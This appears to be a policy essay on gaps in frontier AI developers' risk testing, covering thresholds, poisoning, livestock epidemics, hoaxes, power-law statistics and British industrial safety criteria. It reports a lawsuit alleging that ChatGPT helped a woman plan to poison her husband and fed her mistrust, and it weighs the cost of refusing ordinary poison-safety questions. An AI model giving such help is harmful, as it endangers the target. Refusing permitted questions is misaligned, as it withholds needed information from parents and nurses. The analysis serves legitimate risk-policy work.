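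Anthropic already treats its recent models as able to give novices significant help with known weapons, because it can't confidently rule this out. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, points out that Anthropic has therefore shifted its attention to whether its models can replace or speed up expert researchers. Anthropic asks whether a well-resourced team could use the model instead of recruiting one of the world's few leading specialists. It concluded that Mythos 5.1 fell short of this. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reached the same conclusion about that model.

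A novice acting alone was a fair description of the attacker the industry agreed on in 2025, but Anthropic's current testing covers a wider range of attackers. It does not cover a wider range of harms, because Anthropic's threshold for teams with expert help concerns new weapons with catastrophic potential. Among the thresholds that the Frontier Model Forum collected, Microsoft's started unusually low. Its Medium level applied to a model that gave an existing expert some help with a *known* CBRN threat.

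Developers can't easily test for everything a state or an organised group might do, because governments hold much of the relevant intelligence. Hersman and Nelson acknowledge this and propose partnerships in which people with security clearances combine that intelligence with developers' data on suspicious users.

### When one test can stand in for another

In biology, evaluators learn more from a low score than from a high one, as OpenAI also acknowledges. Ho and Berg point out that written questions leave out many of the difficulties of real work, so a model may answer them well and still be little help in a laboratory.

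*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel et al., 2024) argues that better access to information, which some trials measure, doesn't necessarily make a successful attack more likely, because an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. The paper's reassuring conclusions about the models of 2024 are out of date, but this limitation of the trials remains.

A low score is much less reassuring when evaluators use a test in one subject to judge ability in another. Suppose a language school uses Spanish exam marks to decide who needs Portuguese lessons. A student who does very well in Spanish can probably understand much of a Portuguese newspaper, but a student who fails Spanish may be a native Portuguese speaker.

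A high score in biology is some reason for caution about chemistry, since a model that is good at finding research, planning experiments and explaining procedures in biology may also be good at them in chemistry. A low score is weak evidence about chemistry unless the chemical tasks require the abilities that the model lacked.

OpenAI's combined biological and chemical category works reasonably well when the biological result is high. In the *ChatGPT agent System Card*, from July 2025, OpenAI treated the product as having High capability in the whole category and activated the associated safeguards. That decision didn't require a separate chemical test. Such a test would matter more for a model that scored below the High threshold in biology, because OpenAI might then release it without those safeguards and without knowing how useful it was in chemistry. Even when the safeguards are on, a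 biological test can't show whether they work against chemical misuse.

The worst biological attacks would be more severe than the worst chemical ones. That justifies spending more on biological tests, but it is not evidence that a model's abilities in biology and chemistry rise and fall together. OpenAI could find out whether they do by running both kinds of test on several generations of models. If the scores moved together, it could rely on biology tests most of the time and check chemistry occasionally, but otherwise it would need to run both regularly.

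A test can be a poor guide even to the skill it was meant to measure. Anthropic plans to retire an automated test of DNA design because it increasingly doubts that the results are "meaningful proxies" for whether the designs would work biologically. The marking scheme could fail some valid designs and pass others that wouldn't function. A developer should therefore want good evidence before using a test of one skill to judge another.

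Pannu and colleagues recommend testing for general capabilities, such as the ability to make a disease spread more easily, rather than for particular pathogens or plots. They cite an expert panel that thought it futile to predict exactly how terrorists or hostile states would misuse biology. This approach would cover some attacks that no scenario describes. But evaluators would still have to choose which capabilities to test, and Pannu and colleagues recommend starting with those that could cause a pandemic.

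## Why the tests miss poisonings, attacks on farming and hoaxes

A safety test built around mass deaths can miss a serious poisoning because it has too few victims, an attack on farming because it harms animals and businesses instead of people, and a hoax because it involves no weapon. The evidence of AI's part in these harms is uneven. For poisoning, it includes a lawsuit that cites a user's conversations with ChatGPT. For hoaxes, it includes a picture, AI-generated according to a British minister, that stopped trains in England. For attacks on farming, researchers have issued warnings.

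### The Gates lawsuit

On November 5, 2026, James Gates of North Carolina sued OpenAI in the California Superior Court in San Francisco, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his wife plan to kill him. Daily Pioneer reported the case, *Gates v. OpenAI Inc.* (CGC-26-641965), in *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill him*. No court has ruled on whether his allegations are true.

Gates says he fell violently ill in July 2025 and recovered. In September he found a handwritten note that he took to be a plan to poison him, and it included a reminder to log out of ChatGPT. He went to the police in Charlotte, who searched the couple's home and digital records. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) reported that his wife was arrested that October and charged with attempted first-degree murder and food contamination.

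Prosecutors dropped both charges against Gates's wife in April 2026, citing insufficient evidence. They could not prove an "overt act", according to 100.3 The Edge's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026), and investigators lacked preserved physical evidence and medical records. Gates's civil suit, in which he seeks an unspecified sum, was still open in early November.

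The husband's complaint against OpenAI alleges that ChatGPT gave his wife practical help over several months with poisoning him and concealing it. It also alleges that the chatbot "acted as an echo chamber and amplifier" for her growing mistrust of him. The model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI has since retired, according to Tom's Guide's *Man sues OpenAI alleging ChatGPT helped his wife try to murder him*.

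OpenAI replied that safety is a top priority and that it had banned the user and given information to the police. It also pointed to new crisis resources and stronger safety features in ChatGPT. Daily Pioneer reports that in other pending cases, chatbot companies have argued that a chatbot's output is protected speech and not subject to product liability law, and have denied direct responsibility for their users' crimes.

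### Why one victim is too few

Even if every allegation is true, the case has one victim, who survived, and every numerical threshold in the laws and frameworks is far higher. A hundred poisonings like it would still not meet the American laws' thresholds, because each would be a separate incident.

A model could also fall well short of OpenAI's High threshold for biology and chemistry and still know enough to be dangerous to one person. Someone who wants to harm a member of their own household doesn't need to create a weapon, and much of the relevant knowledge is ordinary medicine.

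Poisoning is awkward to test for, even for a developer that wants to. When a user asks for help with a weapon that could kill thousands, the subject alone is a reason to decline. But worried parents, nurses, pet owners and crime novelists all ask whether something in the house is poisonous, and a model that always declined to answer would sometimes withhold information that could save a life. The dangerous user has a different purpose, which the model has to infer from the conversation. A test that scores a model on its knowledge can't measure how well it infers purpose.

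Anthropic had experts rate Claude Mythos 5.1's help with chemical weapons. The knowledge they tested overlaps with toxicology, so a model they rate highly presumably also knows a good deal about common poisons. But the ratings don't show how the model would respond to someone who wants to poison one person.

### What the case can show about uplift

If the chat logs in the complaint are genuine and complete, they show what the model answered and what it declined, as a refusal test would. They are better evidence in one respect, because a test made up of isolated questions can't show how a model behaves after months of friendly conversation with the same person. According to 100.3 The Edge, Gates's wife treated ChatGPT as a confidant and asked it about work and parenting as well as her marriage.

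The logs can't show how much uplift she got, because nobody knows what she would have found without the model. In 2025, police alleged that she had used ChatGPT "and other online tools", NTD reported. If those other tools gave her the same information, the uplift was small, even if ChatGPT should have refused. It may have been large if she turned to ChatGPT because a search engine hadn't helped. Prosecutors also could not prove that she acted on anything she learned.

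OpenAI has used an argument about uplift to defend itself in a different case. Fortune (2026) reports that the widow of a man killed in a mass shooting in Florida sued the company in May 2026. The attack killed two people and wounded six, and prosecutors say the accused man had consulted ChatGPT beforehand. An OpenAI spokesman said ChatGPT had given factual answers that anyone could find "broadly across public sources on the internet" and had not encouraged anything illegal or harmful.

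OpenAI is in effect saying that the model added little or nothing. That may be true of each fact on its own, but a chatbot can also gather scattered facts, apply them to one person's circumstances and answer follow-up questions. This saves effort and might keep a half-committed person from giving up. An uplift trial could measure whether it makes a practical difference, at least on a harmless task of similar difficulty.

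Gates's "echo chamber" allegation is that ChatGPT fed his wife's suspicions as well as informing her. Even a good uplift trial could not test this. In a trial, researchers give volunteers a goal and measure how far they get. The volunteers have no wish to hurt anyone, so researchers can't learn whether a model can strengthen such a wish. They would need a study that followed how people's attitudes changed over long conversations, and they could not ethically let those conversations run their course.

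Counting similar cases doesn't give the answer either. The Tom's Guide headline calls the Gates case the tenth homicide that ChatGPT "has been accused of abetting in less than two years". That figure counts accusations, and in at least one of the cases the victim is alive. To estimate ChatGPT's effect, one would also need to know how many killers used it without anyone finding out, how many would have killed anyway, and how many people dropped a plan because the model refused to help or dissuaded them. People in the last group don't appear in court records, so a list of lawsuits can only make a chatbot look harmful.

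Counting convictions would miss some real poisonings, whereas counting lawsuits might include some that never took place. Gates found the note about two months after he fell ill, and investigators then lacked the medical and physical evidence to show what had happened. If the allegations are true, a poisoning that left a written note and chat logs still ended without a conviction. Poisonings that leave no such trail may pass for natural illness.

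### A livestock epidemic in pounds and dollars

A disease of animals or crops can cause enormous losses without making anyone ill. Natural epidemics give the best idea of the scale, and Britain's 2001 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease is one of the best documented. The National Audit Office's *The 2001 Outbreak of Foot and Mouth Disease* (2002) puts the direct cost at over £3 billion to the public sector and over £5 billion to the private sector, or more than $11 billion in total at the exchange rates of the time. Between February and September, farmers and officials slaughtered more than six million animals. They killed over four million to control the disease and over two million for welfare reasons, since restrictions on movement had left many uninfected animals stranded in poor conditions.

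This epidemic was natural and had nothing to do with AI. Its cost shows how much damage a livestock epidemic can do, but not how likely an attacker is to start one or how much a model would help.

Documents differ on whether losses of this size count as catastrophic. The losses are about eleven times the $1 billion threshold in OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework and in the laws of California and New York, but far below the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. An attack on farming that cost as much as the British epidemic and killed nobody could therefore fall under the first framework but not the second.

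The American laws count only damaged or lost property, which complicates the comparison. Slaughtered animals are clearly lost property. The National Audit Office found that farmers received over £1.1 billion for animals killed to control the disease and over £200 million for those killed for welfare reasons, a total of nearly $1.9 billion. These payments somewhat overstate the animals' value, because valuers raised their estimates as the slaughter went on and they expected prices to climb. Even so, the animals alone were probably worth more than $1 billion.

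Much of the remaining loss is harder to classify. Local authorities closed most footpaths at the start of the epidemic, which badly hurt rural tourism, and many farms and other businesses suffered knock-on losses that nobody compensated. A court might not count a hotel's lost income as lost property. A smaller epidemic could cost the economy more than $1 billion and still fall below the threshold in both states.

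### Scenarios measured in human deaths

A harm can exceed a monetary threshold without anyone testing for it. Developers choose their own scenarios and evaluations, and the published ones mostly concern disease in people.

A high score on the existing biological tests is some reason for caution about animal and plant disease too. A low score is weak evidence of safety there, as with chemistry, because the model may know more about crops or cattle than about human viruses. To test that knowledge, a developer would need questions written and marked by vets and plant pathologists.

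Anthropic's published crop-protection evaluation of Mythos 5.1 concerns farming directly, but it tested only defence. If developers followed Pannu and colleagues' advice to include pandemic-like events in animals and plants, they could cover the largest attacks on farming while still focusing on catastrophes.

The 2026 position paper on AI scientist agents warns about agricultural misuse. That warning deserves some weight because it comes from people who study those systems, but it doesn't document attacks. The case for testing is that the possible loss is large and a basic test would be cheap. A developer could reasonably ask for more evidence before running an expensive uplift trial.

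Britain's 2001 foot-and-mouth outbreak also shows the risk of planning around a single scenario. The agriculture ministry's contingency plans met European requirements and assumed that no more than ten premises would be infected at once. At least 57 were infected before anyone diagnosed the disease. According to the National Audit Office, the ministry had planned only for the most likely scenario and had given little thought to businesses outside farming. The plans worked only in areas with few cases.

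The ministry prepared for a common, limited outbreak, and an extreme one overwhelmed it. Critics see the reverse mistake in AI testing. The ministry's failure is a reason to take extreme cases seriously, as AI developers do. But Sir John Bourn, the head of the audit office, called for plans "more sensitive to outbreaks of different scales", rather than plans for only the worst.

### The hoax letters of 2001

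Much of the money Britain spent on the disease in 2001 went on responding to it, including £375 million for transporting and disposing of carcasses and £304 million for cleaning and disinfection. A hoax does harm only through fear and the response to that fear. Sending one doesn't require knowing how to make a weapon, so a test of whether a model can help make weapons would not detect its help with a hoax. The House Judiciary Committee's *Anti-Hoax Terrorism Act of 2001* (2001), a report on a bill to punish such hoaxes, observes that someone who wanted to injure people would use a real weapon.

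The bill followed an actual attack in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing a dangerous biological agent killed several people in the United States. Thousands of false alarms followed. Jarboe (2001), a section chief in the FBI's counterterrorism division, told Congress in *Law Enforcement Response to Bioterrorism* that the responses to a real threat and a hoax are "indistinguishable". Responders have to treat each incident as real until a laboratory has shown that it isn't. A specialist team examines the site, and normal work there stops. People who may have been exposed sometimes need decontamination or a trip to hospital, and may be extremely frightened.

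Officials counted the alarms in several ways. The FBI director gave an early total in October 2001, and Jarboe gave a later one. In February 2002, the magazines Government Executive (2002) and Multichannel Merchant (*On the Scene at MTAC*) reported figures from the Postal Inspection Service.

| Source | Period | Count |
|---|---|---|
| FBI | From October 1, 2001, as reported later that month | More than 2,300 incidents, most of them false alarms or practical jokes |
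| Jarboe | Mid-September to November 7, 2001 | More than 7,000 suspicious letters, 950 other incidents and about 29,000 phone calls |
| Multichannel Merchant | Early October 2001 to February 6, 2002 | More than 1,600 cases of suspicious mail, 569 evacuations of postal buildings and 72 hoaxes |
| Government Executive | September 11, 2001 to February 2002 | 17,800 suspicious incidents |

The two postal totals cover nearly the same months but differ by a factor of about eleven, perhaps because one includes every report from the public and the other only the more serious ones. Both are counts of alarms, most of which were not hoaxes. If none of the 72 hoaxes emptied more than one building, at least 497 of the 569 evacuations had some other cause, presumably in most cases an honest mistake by a worried person. Government Executive describes one incident in which police closed a major road in Washington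 and White House officials called the Postal Service over an envelope whose contents turned out to be harmless.

By early November the FBI had opened 305 investigations linked to the letters, more than it had opened for all weapons of mass destruction in any of the previous three years. About 40 people had been charged with hoaxes or threats by December 20, according to the FBI (2001).

The recorded costs of single incidents are modest. The FBI lists one alleged hoax that led a business to evacuate and lose over $1 million in revenue, and another that cost a postal centre $36,550. In the debate reproduced by the House Judiciary Committee, a congressman reported that Norfolk, Virginia, had spent over $70,000 investigating scares that all proved false. The largest of these losses is about a thousandth of the $1 billion threshold in California's law, and it was lost revenue, which may not count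 as property.

Most hoaxes are therefore too minor to qualify as mid-severity harms. The serious ones shut down something people depend on or lead to a death. The committee warned that a hoax could kill people by drawing police and emergency crews away from a real emergency, or by forcing a hospital to evacuate its patients, but it did not cite a death that had already happened.

### Hoax calls to the police

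More recent figures are available for swatting, in which someone makes a false emergency call, usually about an immediate threat to life, to send armed police to an address. The FBI's April 2025 notice *Threat Actors Use "Swatting" to Target Victims Nationwide* describes "multiple recent" incidents. Police forces reported more than 550 attempts in the first months after the FBI began tracking them in May 2023, according to The Week's *Hoax callers menace thousands of people a year*. The magazine considers this a vast undercount, since an independent database recorded more than 770 calls about American schools alone in 2023.

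In *What is swatting and is it getting worse?*, Riedman estimates that police responses to hoax calls about schools cost at least $82.3 million in 2023. Lost lessons, lost work, damage and injuries would bring the total to hundreds of millions. If the estimate covers the same 770 or so calls, each response cost more than $100,000. That seems high, and Riedman calls the figure rough. But even if the true cost was a tenth as large, these calls cost far more than the individual letters of 2001 for which figures exist.

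None of these figures separates calls that involved AI from those that didn't, so they can't show that AI has made swatting worse. Riedman traces such calls back to the 1970s. The problem at schools mostly faded after police arrested several serial callers, one of whom had made hundreds of calls to schools. A few persistent people had apparently caused much of it, and they didn't need a frontier model to do so.

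### The picture that stopped the trains

The clearest recent case in which a synthetic image may have disrupted a public service comes from Lancaster, in north-west England. A magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook the area on the night of December 3, 2025. No damage was reported, but a picture that appeared to show a badly damaged railway bridge spread on social media. Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while staff inspected it. This delayed 32 passenger and freight services, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

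The disruption is well documented, but the part played by AI is less certain. 1News says the picture is "suspected" to be AI-generated. The law firm CMS's *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) notes that two weeks later its precise origin was still unverified and nobody had opened a formal investigation. Lord Hendy, the rail minister, called it AI-generated without qualification in a written answer to Parliament on December 22. The answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), does not explain how anyone had established this.

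The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also treats AI's involvement as a fact in its incident monitor. *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) classifies the event as an AI incident because the picture disrupted critical infrastructure, even though the damage it showed was not real. The monitor's notes on the BBC's coverage mention that someone used a chatbot to analyse the picture. A chatbot's opinion about whether a picture is fake is weak evidence, so we can still say only that someone probably made it with AI.

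Even if AI did produce the picture, the uplift is unknown. People with some skill and time could fake photographs of damage long before image generators. AI may have let someone without that skill do it within hours of an earthquake, when the picture was most believable. That could count as "net new" under OpenAI's criteria, but a delay of an hour and a half is so far below any severity threshold that no framework would require a developer to investigate.

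### Why a persuasion test may not help

Google's exploratory level for manipulation and the EU Code's compulsory category of harmful manipulation seem better suited to hoaxes than a weapons test, because both concern a model's power to change what people believe and do. But one fake picture that caused a short delay falls far short of the severe results that Google's level requires. OpenAI's monitoring after release could catch a user who tried to produce a hoax with OpenAI's products, but not one who used another company's.

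Even with lower thresholds, persuasion tests could miss hoaxes, because they typically measure whether people come to believe something. A hoax can succeed with people who think it is probably false, as long as they can't rule out that it is true and being wrong could have serious consequences. Lord Hendy told Parliament that Network Rail staff treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report, such as a call from a member of the public, and put safety first while they checked. The FBI's responders in 2001 followed the same principle.

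A model's persuasiveness score is therefore a poor guide to the harm it could do through hoaxes. Even a crude fake picture of a damaged bridge might close a railway line if it appeared just after an earthquake. If a camera already showed the bridge intact, a flawless fake might have no effect. It would be more useful to measure how long trained staff need to disprove a false report, and whether AI-made images or recordings lengthen that time.

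## Whether the focus on the worst outcomes is justified

AI developers have good reasons to test for catastrophes first. Whether those reasons also justify leaving smaller harms untested depends partly on how quickly AI-enabled harms become rarer as they get larger, which nobody knows.

### The case for catastrophes first

A one-in-a-thousand chance of an event that kills a million people amounts to 1,000 expected deaths, the same number as 1,000 certain deaths in separate incidents. A developer that wants to save as many lives as possible can't dismiss a disaster just because it is unlikely. A test that slightly lowers the chance of such a disaster could save more lives, on average, than one that reliably prevents a few poisonings.

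Catastrophes also leave little room for trial and error. Many safety rules exist because something went wrong. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, a 2001 guide to how Britain's Health and Safety Executive decides which workplace and public safety risks are tolerable, gives the example of four young people who died while canoeing at Lyme Bay, on England's south coast, in 1993. By 1996 Britain required a licence for companies that ran such activities, which could protect people who went canoeing afterwards. But if the first accident were a pandemic, there might be millions of victims before anyone could write a rule. The Frontier Model Forum adds that catastrophic risks typically give too little warning for developers to react in time.

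A single death is irreversible too, but a developer can still change its product before the same thing happens to someone else.

The third argument concerns marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what people could already do. The Frontier Model Forum considers frameworks most useful where a model creates "heightened marginal risk" and isn't just an equally effective alternative to a search engine. People poisoned others and made hoax calls long before chatbots existed, so a model may add little to either risk. But very few people have ever been able to make a weapon that could kill thousands, so a model could add more to that risk.

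The marginal risk from a model is often low when the harm already existed, but this doesn't follow from the harm being old. Suppose a model raises the success rate of a common crime from 40% to 42%, and that of a very rare one from 0% to 2%. The model has added two percentage points in both cases, although the second change looks more dramatic. If criminals attempt the common crime 10,000 times a year, the model causes 200 extra crimes. A developer that skips the uplift trial because it thinks the marginal risk is low is assuming what the trial would measure.

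The last argument is about limited resources and the side effects of restrictions. Few people are qualified to judge how much a model would help with a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum says that ranking risks by severity lets companies allocate resources in proportion to likelihood and impact. It also says that the biological skills that could help someone make a weapon are closely related to those that help researchers discover drugs. Restrictions therefore harm legitimate users too, and wider restrictions harm more of them, such as parents and nurses who ask about household poisons.

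The point about legitimate users is a strong objection to making models refuse more questions, but a weak one to measuring what models can do. A developer that found a problem could respond in other ways, such as watching for signs of intent over a long conversation.

### How much of the harm lies in the largest events

Whether the largest events account for most of the expected deaths depends on how event sizes are distributed. Researchers often describe wars and terrorist attacks with a power law, in which doubling the size of an event always divides its frequency by the same number. If the exponent, written α, is 2, that number is four. With a higher exponent, large events are rarer.

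Suppose that events have a minimum size m and that α is greater than 2. The frequency of events that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α). Each of them kills x people, so together they contribute deaths in proportion to x^(1−α). If we add up the contributions of all events larger than X and divide by the total for all events larger than m, we get a simple formula:

Share of expected deaths from events larger than X = (X/m)^(2−α)

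For example, if m = 10 and α = 2.4, events with more than 50 deaths account for 5^(−0.4), or about 53%, of the expected deaths.

| Exponent α | Share of deaths from events above 50 deaths | Share of deaths from events above 1,000 deaths | How many events exceed 1,000 deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4 | 53% | 16% | About 1 in 630 |
| 2.1 | 85% | 63% | About 1 in 160 |

A small change in the exponent greatly changes the share of expected deaths that a threshold leaves out. At an exponent of 2.1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths, and a threshold of 1,000 leaves out only 37% of them. At 2.4, a threshold of 50, like California's, leaves out almost half, and a threshold of 1,000 leaves out 84%. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its threshold at "thousands", leaves out still more. The argument from expected harm can therefore justify a threshold of 50 much more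 easily than one of 1,000.

Events can be grouped by death toll into tenfold ranges, such as 10 to 100 and 100 to 1,000. If α is exactly 2, every range contributes the same number of expected deaths. If α is 2.1, each range contributes about 79% as many as the one below it, and if α is 2.4, only about 40%. If α is 2 or less, the total has no limit, so the answer depends on how large an event could be.

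Even at 2.4, though, a developer would be right to pay far more attention to one large event than to one small one, because events above 1,000 deaths are on average a hundred times as deadly as events in general.

### What past terrorist attacks suggest

The exponent of 2.4 comes from data on real attacks. In *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) used a database of more than 28,000 attacks worldwide between 1968 and June 2006. They found that a power law with an exponent of 2.38 (standard error 0.06) fitted the number of deaths well for attacks that killed at least 12 people. They tested and rejected a log-normal distribution, another common way of describing quantities with a few very large values.

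Other estimates of the exponent differ enough to change how much of the expected death toll comes from the largest attacks. Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism*, an earlier study of attacks up to 2004, found an exponent "close to two". *A generalized aggregation-disintegration model for the frequency of severe terrorist attacks* (2009) gives 2.4, plus or minus 0.2, for attacks with at least ten deaths. If the true figure is 2.2, attacks with more than 1,000 deaths account for about 40% of the expected deaths, but if it is 2.6, they account for about 6%.

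The formula also leaves out every attack below the minimum size. Of the 9,101 fatal attacks that Clauset and colleagues analysed, 8,554 killed fewer than 12 people. Even if each had killed only one person, they would account for more than a fifth of the roughly 39,600 deaths in the data. The September 11, 2001 attack on New York, which the database lists with 2,749 deaths, accounts for about 7% of the total.

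The database counts an attack on one target in one city on one day as one event, so the September 11 attacks appear as three. American lawmakers made a similar choice when they limited catastrophic risk to a "single incident". Someone who counts connected attacks as one event will find more very large events in the same history.

Clauset and colleagues conclude that small and large terrorist attacks fit a single pattern, and that researchers have no statistical reason to explain the large ones differently. *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations* (2009) compares this to the study of earthquakes. Seismologists learn about large quakes from small ones, because both follow a power law and have the same physical causes. If the same were true of AI-enabled attacks, a developer that ignored the smaller ones would miss useful evidence about the larger ones.

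The comparison has limits, because two attacks can lie on the same curve and still require completely different skills. Clauset and colleagues accept that large attacks may well be different "from an operational standpoint", which is the standpoint that matters to someone testing a model.

### Why AI could change the pattern

The largest attack in the data killed fewer than 3,000 people. A pandemic that killed three million would be about a thousand times larger, so using the curve to estimate its probability means extrapolating far beyond the evidence. Nearly all the attacks also stopped killing people once they were over, whereas a disease can keep spreading.

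AI could make the tail either lighter or heavier. If it mostly helps people with little skill carry out modest attacks, small attacks will become more common relative to large ones, and the share of deaths in the tail will fall. The share will rise if AI mostly helps small groups do what only states could do before. The 2009 model of attack severity attributes the pattern to terrorist cells merging and breaking apart. If AI lets a small cell do the work of a large one, that explanation might no longer apply.

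The same 2009 work reports that the exponent differs by weapon type, and that the power law no longer holds when researchers separate attacks by region or tactic. The overall exponent therefore describes a particular mixture of attacks. If AI changes that mixture, it will probably change the exponent.

Clauset and colleagues point out that the pattern survived the fall of communism, the end of many terrorist groups and decades of new technology. That might make a sudden break less likely, but their data covers only violence meant to create fear for political purposes. It doesn't include domestic poisonings, laboratory accidents or AI systems acting outside human control, so it can't be used to estimate how the sizes of those harms are distributed.

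### Limiting every size of accident

Safety regulators in other industries use a frequency–number curve, or FN-curve, as an alternative to a single cut-off. It shows how often an activity might kill N or more people, for every value of N. The regulator can then set a maximum frequency for each size of accident, so that larger accidents have to be rarer but smaller ones are still limited.

HSE used such curves to help develop its main criterion. It regards the risk from a major industrial site as intolerable if an accident there that kills 50 or more people is estimated to happen more than once in 5,000 years. The figure comes from a group of industrial installations on Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and after some improvements ministers judged the risk just tolerable.

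HSE set the limit for only one size of accident. In its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, HSE told inspectors to treat that limit as one point on a straight line with a slope of −1 on logarithmic axes. Under this rule, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be ten times as rare.

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 10 or more | Once in 1,000 years |
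| 50 or more (HSE's own criterion) | Once in 5,000 years |
| 100 or more | Once in 10,000 years |
| 1,000 or more | Once in 100,000 years |

A slope of −1 corresponds to a power law with α = 2, so the line allows the same number of expected deaths in every tenfold range of death tolls. It gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together. HSE considered adding such a weight, but noted in its guidance that researchers had recently questioned the idea, and told inspectors to rely on the expected number of deaths instead.

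A regulator that checks only the limit at 50 deaths can miss an excessive risk of smaller accidents. If a site's accidents follow a power law with α = 2.4 and the site only just meets that limit, it would have an accident with ten or more deaths about once in 525 years, nearly twice as often as the line allows.

HSE also considers the risk to each individual. It suggests that no member of the public should face a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year from an activity that others carry on in the wider interest of society. It regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, the company must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable, which means taking any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

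A harm can deserve attention because it falls unfairly on a few people, even if the average risk is tiny. In the late 1990s, domestic gas killed about one in 1.5 million people in Britain each year, which is below HSE's threshold for broadly acceptable risk. HSE still took action against landlords who skipped cheap safety checks, because they were putting their tenants, often young people, in greater danger.

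International safety standards take a similar view. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a goal safety planners might set. They also write that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their AI systems. Without such a list, a company can't know which smaller harms it has left out.

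AI developers couldn't simply adopt the British figures. HSE warns that its 50-death criterion applies directly only to major industrial installations and may not suit even a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium. Chemical plant operators can also draw on long experience of how often valves and tanks fail, while AI developers have little such experience. The Frontier Model Forum says that developers' estimates are mostly qualitative. When developers do use numbers, these often come from experts instead of historical data.

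A developer could still apply the idea behind the curve without the numbers, by defining several levels of harm, testing for each, and requiring stronger safeguards at the higher levels. Google's lower thresholds for CBRN attacks are a step in this direction. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the acceptable level of estimated risk, and allows the limit to be qualitative.

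The same work notes that the choice of criterion may reflect an ethical view, such as a concern for utility, fairness or human rights. This partly explains why people disagree about the focus on catastrophes. Someone who wants to minimise total deaths will put most effort where the most deaths are likely. But someone who thinks each person has a right to a certain level of protection won't accept leaving one person without it because others face something worse. HSE combines both views, and its principles remain in force. HSE (2025) said it was moving the framework from the archived 2001 guide to its website and did not intend to change the principles.

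### What 272 experts expect

The largest recent attempt to quantify AI risks strongly supports concern about catastrophes, if its numbers can be trusted. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then change their own. The survey had three rounds, and 214 people completed all of them.

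The survey covered 24 risks, from discrimination to weapons. Experts estimated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of answers for each risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each one, an expert distributed 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years. MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published the scale. In terms of deaths and financial loss, the top three levels are:

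- *Substantial*: 1 to 99 deaths, or $1 million to $100 million.
- *Severe*: up to a million deaths, or $100 million to $10 billion.
- *Catastrophic*: more than a million deaths, or at least $100 billion.

The scale also covers harms such as loss of privacy and damage to democracy. The experts gave two sets of estimates, one for "business as usual" and one for a world in which companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. These are the results for the five risks with the highest average severity:

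| Risk | Average severity out of 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Between 5% and 10% |

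Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With precautions, five risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. These probabilities can't be added up because one disaster could involve several of the risks.

The severity scores make the gap between a catastrophe and a smaller harm look much narrower than it is. In MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, the score is an average of severity levels numbered from 1 to 5. For example, a risk with a 30% chance of substantial harm, 15% of severe harm and 5% of catastrophic harm scores 2.55. Catastrophic harm is level 5 and substantial harm is level 3, so a catastrophe counts for only five-thirds as much. If we count expected deaths instead, the 5% chance of catastrophe (at least a million deaths) amounts to at least 50,000, while the 30% chance of substantial harm (at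 most 99 deaths) amounts to fewer than 30.

The estimated risk also far exceeds the British limit for industrial sites. If we extended HSE's line far beyond its intended range, it would allow an accident with a million deaths once in 100 million years. The experts' 12% chance over five years is about 2.5% a year, or roughly 2.5 million times as much. The comparison is unfair because the experts were judging all the world's AI rather than one site, and because a catastrophe in the survey needn't kill anyone. But even if the experts overestimated the danger a thousandfold, and only one in a hundred of the catastrophes they had in mind involved a million deaths, the risk would still exceed the limit.

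The survey is less helpful for judging how much smaller harms add up to. Each expert had only 100 points to distribute, so nobody could record that a smaller harm was likely to happen thousands of times. However, Saeri and colleagues raised the survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. This suggests that many separate frauds could together count as a catastrophe in the survey, though not under California's law, which counts one incident at a time.

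The experts' list of dangers also differs from the developers' frameworks, although both include weapons, cyberattacks and dangerous capabilities. A test of one model cannot measure competition between developers, the concentration of power, inequality or environmental harm. The last two both stayed above 10% even with precautions. Someone who accepts the survey as a reason to focus on catastrophes should also conclude that developers are testing for only some of them.

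The experts also rated users and the general public as the most vulnerable to AI risks. They assigned most of the responsibility for addressing those risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They rated farming as one of the less vulnerable parts of the economy, but the survey grouped it with mining, construction and manufacturing, so the rating is weak evidence about livestock or crops in particular.

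### Judging the improbable

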